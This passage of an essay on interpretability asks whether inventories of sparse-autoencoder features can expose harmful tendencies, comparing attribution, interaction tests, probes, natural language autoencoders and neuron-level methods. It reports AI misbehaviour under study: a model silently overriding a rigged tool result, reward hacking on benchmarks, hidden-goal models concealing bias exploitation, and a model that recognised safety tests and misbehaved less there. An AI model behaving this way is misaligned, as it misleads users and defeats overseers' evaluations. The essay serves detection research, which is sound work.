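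Some totals that researchers have measured in real models fail these tests. The assistant axis fails the prediction test for harmful answers because the choice of role still mattered when distance from the assistant was the same. Some lie-detecting probes fail the new-context test because they didn't work on new kinds of lies.

Probably no real total passes the same-total test perfectly. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) casts doubt on whether most everyday totals and averages meet even a weak version of it. Woodward accepts totals that nearly pass. The behaviour of a gas depends almost entirely on quantities such as its temperature and pressure, and the exact positions of the molecules matter only in extraordinarily rare cases. A safety auditor can't dismiss exceptions as easily, because a model might deceive people only in rare situations. If an auditor tried 300 random mixtures with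 the same total and found no exception, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such mixtures are exceptions. But the remaining exceptions could still matter a great deal if a particular kind of conversation tends to produce one of them.

### Objections to proportionality

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014), the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality can't do what its supporters want. Woodward's earlier version required each value of the cause to match a different value of the effect. Franklin-Hall considers a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so this variable meets the requirement, and the rule gives no reason to prefer "red or not red".

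Interpretability researchers often use variables like this one. When they contrast two sets of prompts, they learn that one set's mixture of features leads to a behaviour and the other's doesn't, but they learn nothing about mixtures that appear in neither set.

Woodward accepts the objection and now prefers whichever explanation more fully shows what the effect depends on. Blanchard (2020) similarly replies in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* that the red explanation contains everything the scarlet-or-cyan one does and also covers what would have happened with other colours. This seems right to me, but incomplete.

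Franklin-Hall's second objection is that a preference for fuller explanations goes too far. Suppose Sophie would also peck if someone tickled her chin, fed her or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. "The target was red, or someone tickled her, fed her or stimulated her" covers more possibilities than "the target was red", but it isn't a better explanation. Requiring stability doesn't help, because the variable can also include background conditions, as in "the target was red and the light was on". The explanation is then only that Sophie was in one of the situations in which she pecks. The equivalent for a language model would be that it deceived the user because it was in one of the states in which it deceives users. An auditor can guard against this by fixing a sum's weights before looking at the cases the sum is meant to explain.

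Blanchard replies that the catch-all explanation omits the fact that changing the colour alone would have prevented this particular peck. Woodward points out that colour and tickling can vary independently and work by different routes, since a blindfold would block the effect of colour but not of tickling. He concludes that an explanation should list them as separate causes. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* is more tolerant of the catch-all variable and holds that the answer depends on which possibilities are under consideration. If tickling is one of them, the paper allows that the broader variable can be counted as more proportional.

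Woodward's reply creates a difficulty for sums of features. A target can't be both scarlet and crimson, but reassurance and brevity can both be active, and researchers can change either one alone. In this respect, features are more like redness and tickling than like two shades of red. A weighted sum loses less information than the catch-all variable, because anyone who knows the weights can still work out what removing reassurance would do. But the sum doesn't show the routes by which the features affect the answer. If later layers combine the features into one score, a single intervention on that score will block all their effects, and the sum describes a real stage in the computation. If each feature affects the answer by its own route, further training might disable one route and leave the rest, so a list of separate causes would be the better description.

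The philosophers Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober object to the demand for a one-to-one match. Suppose Y depends on X, and X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6. It would be absurd to deny that X = 3 caused Y = 6 just because X = 22 would have done the same. Woodward has dropped the demand and now holds that proportionality allows coarse explanations but doesn't require them. On that view, a full list of the hundred features would explain a misleading answer as well as their sum does, if the list included each feature's weight. Without the weights, nobody could tell from the list which mixtures of features lead to a misleading answer.

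## What would have to be added to a feature inventory?

An inventory entry usually has a label, a few example passages and perhaps a note on the effect of steering with the feature. This is not enough to predict what a mixture of features will do. An entry would also need the feature's contribution to particular behaviours, its joint effects with other features, the features it tends to be active with, and its connections to features in other layers. The inventory as a whole would need a measure of what the sparse autoencoder leaves out, and a way to relate its features to directions for whole behaviours.

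### What each feature contributes to a behaviour

An auditor can interpret a contribution of +0.06 only after specifying a behaviour and a context. The behaviour has to be expressed as a number, m, computed from the model's output. In the savings example, m could be the log-odds of "yes" over "no" in conversations where the plan is unsound. The auditor would also compute m for sound plans, because "yes" is an honest answer in those conversations.

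The direct method is to ablate each active feature and rerun the model, which for Claude 3 Sonnet would take up to 300 runs per token. A cheaper method uses the gradient g, a list of how fast m changes as each number in the activation changes. One pass forward through the network and one backward give the estimates for every feature at once:

contribution of feature i ≈ aᵢ (dᵢ · g)

Ablating feature i changes the activation by −aᵢdᵢ. If m changes at a steady rate along the way, it falls by aᵢ(dᵢ · g). The attribution score that OpenAI's Dupre la Tour and Mossing used to find the "provocative" feature is a version of this quantity, with aᵢ measured from its average instead of from zero.

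The rate is often not steady, and the toy model shows what goes wrong. To have a gradient, the features must be able to take values between 0 and 1, so let the pair that works only together contribute 6xy to the log-odds, and the pair in which either is enough contribute 6(x + y − xy). With every feature fully active, the estimates are:

| Arrangement | Estimate per feature | Sum of estimates | True effect of removing all | Path-averaged estimate per feature |
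|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sum (100 features) | 0.06 | 6 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Both needed | 6 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Either enough | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The gradient counts the AND pair twice and misses the redundant pair completely. An auditor can catch both errors by removing all the features together in one extra run and comparing the result with the sum of the estimates.

The last column comes from a standard fix called integrated gradients. The auditor raises all the features from zero to full strength in small steps, computes the gradient at each step and averages the results. The estimates then add up to the true total. But each feature in both pairs now gets 3, so the auditor can't tell the pairs apart from one number per feature.

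### Joint effects

To separate them, the auditor has to vary two features together. Let f(i, j) be the behaviour score with both features active, f(i) and f(j) the scores with only one, and f(none) the score with neither. The interaction is

f(i, j) − f(i) − f(j) + f(none)

For the AND pair, the log-odds are 2 with both features and −4 otherwise, so the interaction is 2 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 6. For the redundant pair, the interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 − 4 = −6. For two features from the weak sum, it is −3.88 + 3.94 + 3.94 − 4 = 0. A positive interaction means that the features depend on each other, a negative one that their effects overlap, and zero that their effects add. Lim and colleagues' experiment on keeping a secret did not include this calculation.

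Whether two features interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose two features each add 3 to baseline log-odds of −4. The interaction is zero in log-odds, but the probabilities are 1.8% with neither feature, 26.9% with either one and 88.1% with both, which gives an interaction of 36 percentage points. An inventory that recorded interactions in probabilities would contain many pairs like this one.

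The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, which make about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs. Each pair requires a separate run with both features changed. At a million runs per second, testing every pair on a single text would take 18 years, and testing every triple would take about 11 million times as long.

Measuring the interaction of every pair of features active on one token is manageable, since 300 features make only 44,850 pairs. But this misses backup features that are inactive on that token, like those Prakash and colleagues found behind refusals. The interaction between two features also depends on which others are active. If a behaviour needs three features, any two of them have an interaction of zero when the third is absent and 6 when it is present.

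In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026), an independent researcher, tried learning the interactions between features instead of testing them. Claflin took an SAE with 50,000 features for OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and trained a second component to predict the SAE's error from the active features. One part of the component adds features up, and another multiplies them in pairs. The multiplying part gives each feature 300 numbers and computes every pairwise product from them, so it needs about 15 million numbers instead of 1.25 billion, one for each pair.

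In Claflin's results, the adding part did 95.5% of the correcting and the multiplying part 4.5%. This fits Ma, Mei and Sala's finding that the separate effects of features explain most of their joint effect, but it is poor evidence about rare harmful combinations. A combination that occurs in one text in a million adds almost nothing to the average error, so training is unlikely to capture it. Claflin also found a learned interaction with a non-additive effect on word choice (p = 0.027), but chose it from 7,500 candidates because it responded most to the experimental conditions.

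Group ablation removes many features together, which avoids the search through pairs. With all hundred features of the weak sum active, the probability of a misleading answer is 88%. Removing 10 features lowers it to 80%, removing 50 lowers it to 27%, and removing all of them lowers it to 1.8%. One would expect this gradual decline from a distributed tendency. The auditor still has to choose which features to remove, and can do so by ranking them by contribution, since 0.06 stands out if most features contribute nothing.

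In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire ran a group ablation on an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each pass through the network they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. So weakly active neurons matter little to ordinary prediction, even when they are all removed together. That counts against the idea that everything the model does is a sum of faint signals. One behaviour could still come from many weak contributions, because a strongly active neuron can contribute very little to that behaviour, and because an average over ordinary text doesn't show what happens in rare conversations.

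### Which features are active together

Features that are often active together, such as Claflin's example of "fire" and "hearth", need not interact. Whether features interact depends on what their combination does. For example, "surprise" leads to joy next to "birthday" and to anxiety next to "diagnosis". An inventory needs to record both which features are active together and what their combinations do, because a dangerous combination matters only if it occurs.

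The auditor can test whether two features tend to be active together by counting the texts in which both are active and comparing that count with what chance would give. Two features that are each active in 30% of texts would both be active in 9% if they were independent and in 11.1% if their correlation were 0.1. About 800 texts are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

A table of feature pairs can still miss the danger. In the earlier example, where one text in a thousand is dangerous, the correlation between any two of the hundred weak-sum features is only 0.0017, and detecting it in a single pair would take about 2.7 million texts. But an auditor who knew which hundred features to count would need only a few thousand texts, because most would have around 30 of the features active, while the handful of dangerous ones would have around 90.

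The auditor therefore needs the contributions first, to choose which features to count, and can then use the count to identify dangerous conversations. To find conversations too rare to turn up in a sample, the auditor could search for texts that raise the weighted total. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents do something similar for single neurons, and the agents wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The method is untested for a total over a hundred features, but that seems a natural next experiment.

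The inventory would also need a time window within which features count as active together. Reassurance might be active in the first sentence of a reply and vagueness in the third, so both shape the answer without ever being active on the same token. Work on SAEs for whole turns of conversation, as in the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), could help with this.

### What the SAE leaves out

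The reconstruction error also contributes, although it isn't a feature on the list. The same formula estimates its contribution as error · g, the error multiplied by the gradient. Suppose an SAE had learned only 60 of the hundred weak-sum features. If the auditor replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, the log-odds of a misleading answer would fall from 2 to −0.4 and the probability from 88% to 40%. The error would account for 2.4 of the 6 units, or 40% of the effect.

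Researchers usually report the error for text in general, and the usual figures can understate it. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model typically degraded its predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq argues that the figures mislead because papers treat a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 like a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is much worse. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed, but pointed out that converting a loss into an amount of computation is hard to do well.

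In Claflin's tests, using the SAE's reconstruction also shifted the model's predictions about three times as far as a random error of the same size did. Adding a component that predicted part of the SAE's error from the active features reduced that ratio to 2.1, so some of what the SAE missed depended on combinations of features it already had. Training the SAE and this component together reduced the reconstruction error by 41%. These figures come from one layer of one small model.

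These general figures don't show how much of a particular behaviour the SAE's error carries. An SAE could rebuild 95% of the variation in the activations and still miss the direction that matters for lying, or rebuild 65% and miss nothing relevant. Moustafa and colleagues' probes suggest that in Gemma-2-27B the error held little extra signal about lies. If a measurement showed that the error carried 40% of a behaviour, the auditor would learn that the list is inadequate but not what is missing from it.

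### How features connect

Elhage and colleagues wanted to show that features for deception take no part in particular circuits, which requires a record of the connections between features. SAEs make this hard. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that an SAE feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so a circuit traced through those neurons can become too large to study. A transcoder replaces the neurons with a small number of active features, and the direct connection between an earlier feature i and a later feature j becomes simple:

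connection = aᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes and eⱼ is the direction that feature j reads. The product dᵢ · eⱼ is the same for every text, and only aᵢ varies. An attribution graph maps these connections for one prompt, ending at the model's output.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a natural language autoencoder to investigate a suspicious reply by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report tool results accurately.

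In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its answer, it drew on both its own earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. The relevant features were about the last digits of numbers, and their labels would not have alarmed anyone. The connections between features made it possible to explain the misleading report as a result of competition between harmless parts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model represented deception only at the moment it gave the answer, which they interpreted as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive.

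In May 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reported that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. If it holds up, auditors could use these connections to help choose which features to test.

A graph explains one reply to one prompt, and the model may use a different route for the next prompt. Graphs are also unreadable unless someone drops the weak connections. In the weak sum, each of the hundred features supplies 1% of the total, so their connections would be among the first dropped. To find such a tendency, an auditor would have to search instead for later features with unusually many small inputs.

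### Directions for whole behaviours

As with refusal, the SAE equation splits a behaviour-level direction r into feature directions plus a difference in error. Multiplying both sides by r and dividing by its squared length turns this into shares:

share of feature i = (āᵢ on one set − āᵢ on the other)(dᵢ · r) / ‖r‖²

The shares of all the features and the error add up to 1, though some may be negative. In the earlier refusal example with a hundred equal features, each has a share of 1%, so a list with only 60 of them would account for 60% of the direction. Luo and colleagues' best combination of 400 features rebuilt 0.68 of the length of Gemma-2-9B's refusal direction. Its share is 46%, because shares depend on the square of the length.

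A feature's share of the direction can differ from its contribution to the behaviour. In the earlier mixture of reassurance and warmth, warmth would make up 50% of the direction but contribute nothing to misleading answers. The auditor should therefore also rebuild the direction from the listed features alone, steer with it, and compare the effect with that of steering with the full direction.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) shows that a direction can be useful before anyone has broken it down into features. Reward hacking means satisfying the letter of a score without doing the task, such as by copying a memorised solution. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. The team averaged activations over simple invented coding examples and subtracted one average from another to get a direction that accompanied the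 cheating. The internet texts that activated this direction most included passages about computer makers tuning machines for speed tests and about an AI system that hid information in images so that it could cheat. Goodfire could therefore interpret the direction from example passages, much as researchers label a single feature.

### An extended entry

For one of the hundred features in the weak sum, an entry with all six additions might look like this:

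| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Reassuring phrases |
| Behaviour and context | A misleading answer when someone who has put all their savings into a plan asks whether it will work |
| Contribution | +0.06 to the log-odds, from a baseline of −4 |
| Joint effects | No interaction with the other 99 features; with all 100 active, removing this one lowers the probability from 88.1% to 87.4%, and removing all of them lowers it to 1.8% |
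| Active together | Active in 30% of ordinary texts and 90% of these conversations, where about 90 of the 100 are active at once |
| Reconstruction error | Carries none of the effect |
| Connections | Feeds the same later score as the other 99 |
| Behaviour-level direction | 1% of the direction that separates these conversations from ordinary texts; the 100 features together account for all of it |

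The numbers for this feature alone look harmless, but the figures for the group show the risk. An inventory would therefore also need entries for groups, each listing its members, their weights, the baseline and the contexts that activate them together. An auditor can check the predictions of such an entry. The entry for this group would predict that the model misleads the user about 80% of the time when 90 of the features are active. If the rate under the same condition in new conversations is 20%, something in the entry is wrong.

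### Could a probe do the job alone?

Most of these fields require the auditor to name a behaviour first. An auditor who can define misleading answers well enough to compute each feature's contribution to them probably also has examples of misleading and honest answers. They could use these examples to train a probe, or to subtract the model's average activations on one set from those on the other. That would take an afternoon, while the extended inventory might take months. The additions also seem to remove the main attraction of inventories, which was that nobody had to decide beforehand what to look for.

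Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view after testing SAEs on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, describes the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems with whatever method works. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations, but later couldn't tell how useful a better score was. The team had also predicted that a probe built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. The team now recommends trying prompts, steering and probes first, and judging any method by how well it does on a task that tests something useful.

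Their leading example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing safety tests, largely because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this simple steering, although researchers had hoped that SAEs would find cleaner directions.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its approach as well. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically focused on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other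 levels of abstraction.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models have been involved in real security incidents that need to be explained. They also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading their output catches less. These are reasons to look inside models now with whatever tools are ready. So two of the best-equipped teams no longer treat a full decomposition as their main goal, though these reasons don't show that it is impossible.

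Critics of the change worry that it rewards short-term results. Major scientific advances have often come from curiosity, and Newton would have struggled to predict how a theory of mechanics would change the world. The DeepMind team agrees that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should pursue it, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

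### Finding what nobody thought to test for

The strongest reply to the objection is that a probe can only find what its designers thought of. The DeepMind team accepts this and still considers SAEs powerful for discovery, citing cases in which they helped researchers extract a hidden goal and notice that a model was planning ahead. But it argues that a purpose-built dataset serves researchers better once they know what they are looking for. It therefore seems sensible to use a feature list to identify possible harmful tendencies, then use probes to investigate them.

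It is still unclear whether a list of features is the best way to identify possible harmful tendencies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the hidden-goal challenge, in which a model exploits supposed biases of reward models and conceals that it does so. AI agents investigated the model with various tools, including an SAE trained only on general text, which did not reliably help them. The SAE surfaced features for individual biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that linked them. This result may be specific to that SAE, since Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature in their copy of the model that was active across several of the biases, though its label would have led an auditor to look elsewhere.

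### Reading whole activations as text

Agents did much better with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a whole activation in words instead of listing its features. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

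‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The descriptions in the study let the reconstructor recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. The researchers first train both parts on summaries of text, and without that step some runs produced gibberish even as the reconstruction improved. They looked for hidden codes by shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. These changes did little damage to the reconstruction, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

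With an NLA, agents identified the hidden goal even without access to the data used to train it into the model. Typically, an agent provoked one of the odd behaviours and then read descriptions that identified it as a known bias of reward models. The NLA began as a copy of the suspect model, so it probably drew on information already in that model. The NLA didn't help agents find more of the individual behaviours, and descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the general idea.

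NLAs have also pointed researchers to questions they had not thought to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions of one such prompt referred to a Russian-speaking user before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

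The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, an NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records included a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than specific details, and statements that recur over several tokens are more often true. These checks work only for statements about the text, which a reader can verify, and there is no equivalent check for statements about what the model intends.

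An NLA also can't replace the additions above. Its description doesn't show which part of the activation produced which phrase, how much each part affected the reply or what the missing 20% to 40% contains. It has no entries to check one by one, so it can raise suspicions but can't show that anything is absent. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, another method of this kind, uses the network's gradients to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, mainly because it discards groups of activations that give poor readings.

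### Are networks more legible than researchers feared?

A different reply is that inventories have been disappointing because researchers listed the wrong things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that they should list the network's own neurons. He helped find the example that introduced superposition to the field, in which an image model seemed to spread a car feature across dog neurons. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread it, because nothing later in the network recovers the car from that combination of neurons.

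Cammarata's main evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model from those early studies. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, those versions should instead have combined unrelated concepts in single neurons.

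Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one of the two signs, positive or negative, that a neuron's activation can take.) In his account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things grew by small steps. One detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as "one job".

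The companion study by Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is easy because random text rarely resembles the right passage. A harder test used the description to predict the neuron's activity on each token. Replacing strong activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by ablating the neuron.

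Neurons also seem useful in practice. Working with Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons chosen from their descriptions and the passages that activate them most, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained steering methods. Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

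If Cammarata is right, some of the additions become much easier. A list of neurons has a fixed length, doesn't depend on the settings of an SAE and leaves no reconstruction error at the layers it describes. We would still need to measure joint effects and joint activity, because a hundred neurons with perfectly clear labels can each add 0.06 to the log-odds of a misleading answer. Shone and Dunlap report that language models distribute even single facts across interpretable neurons.
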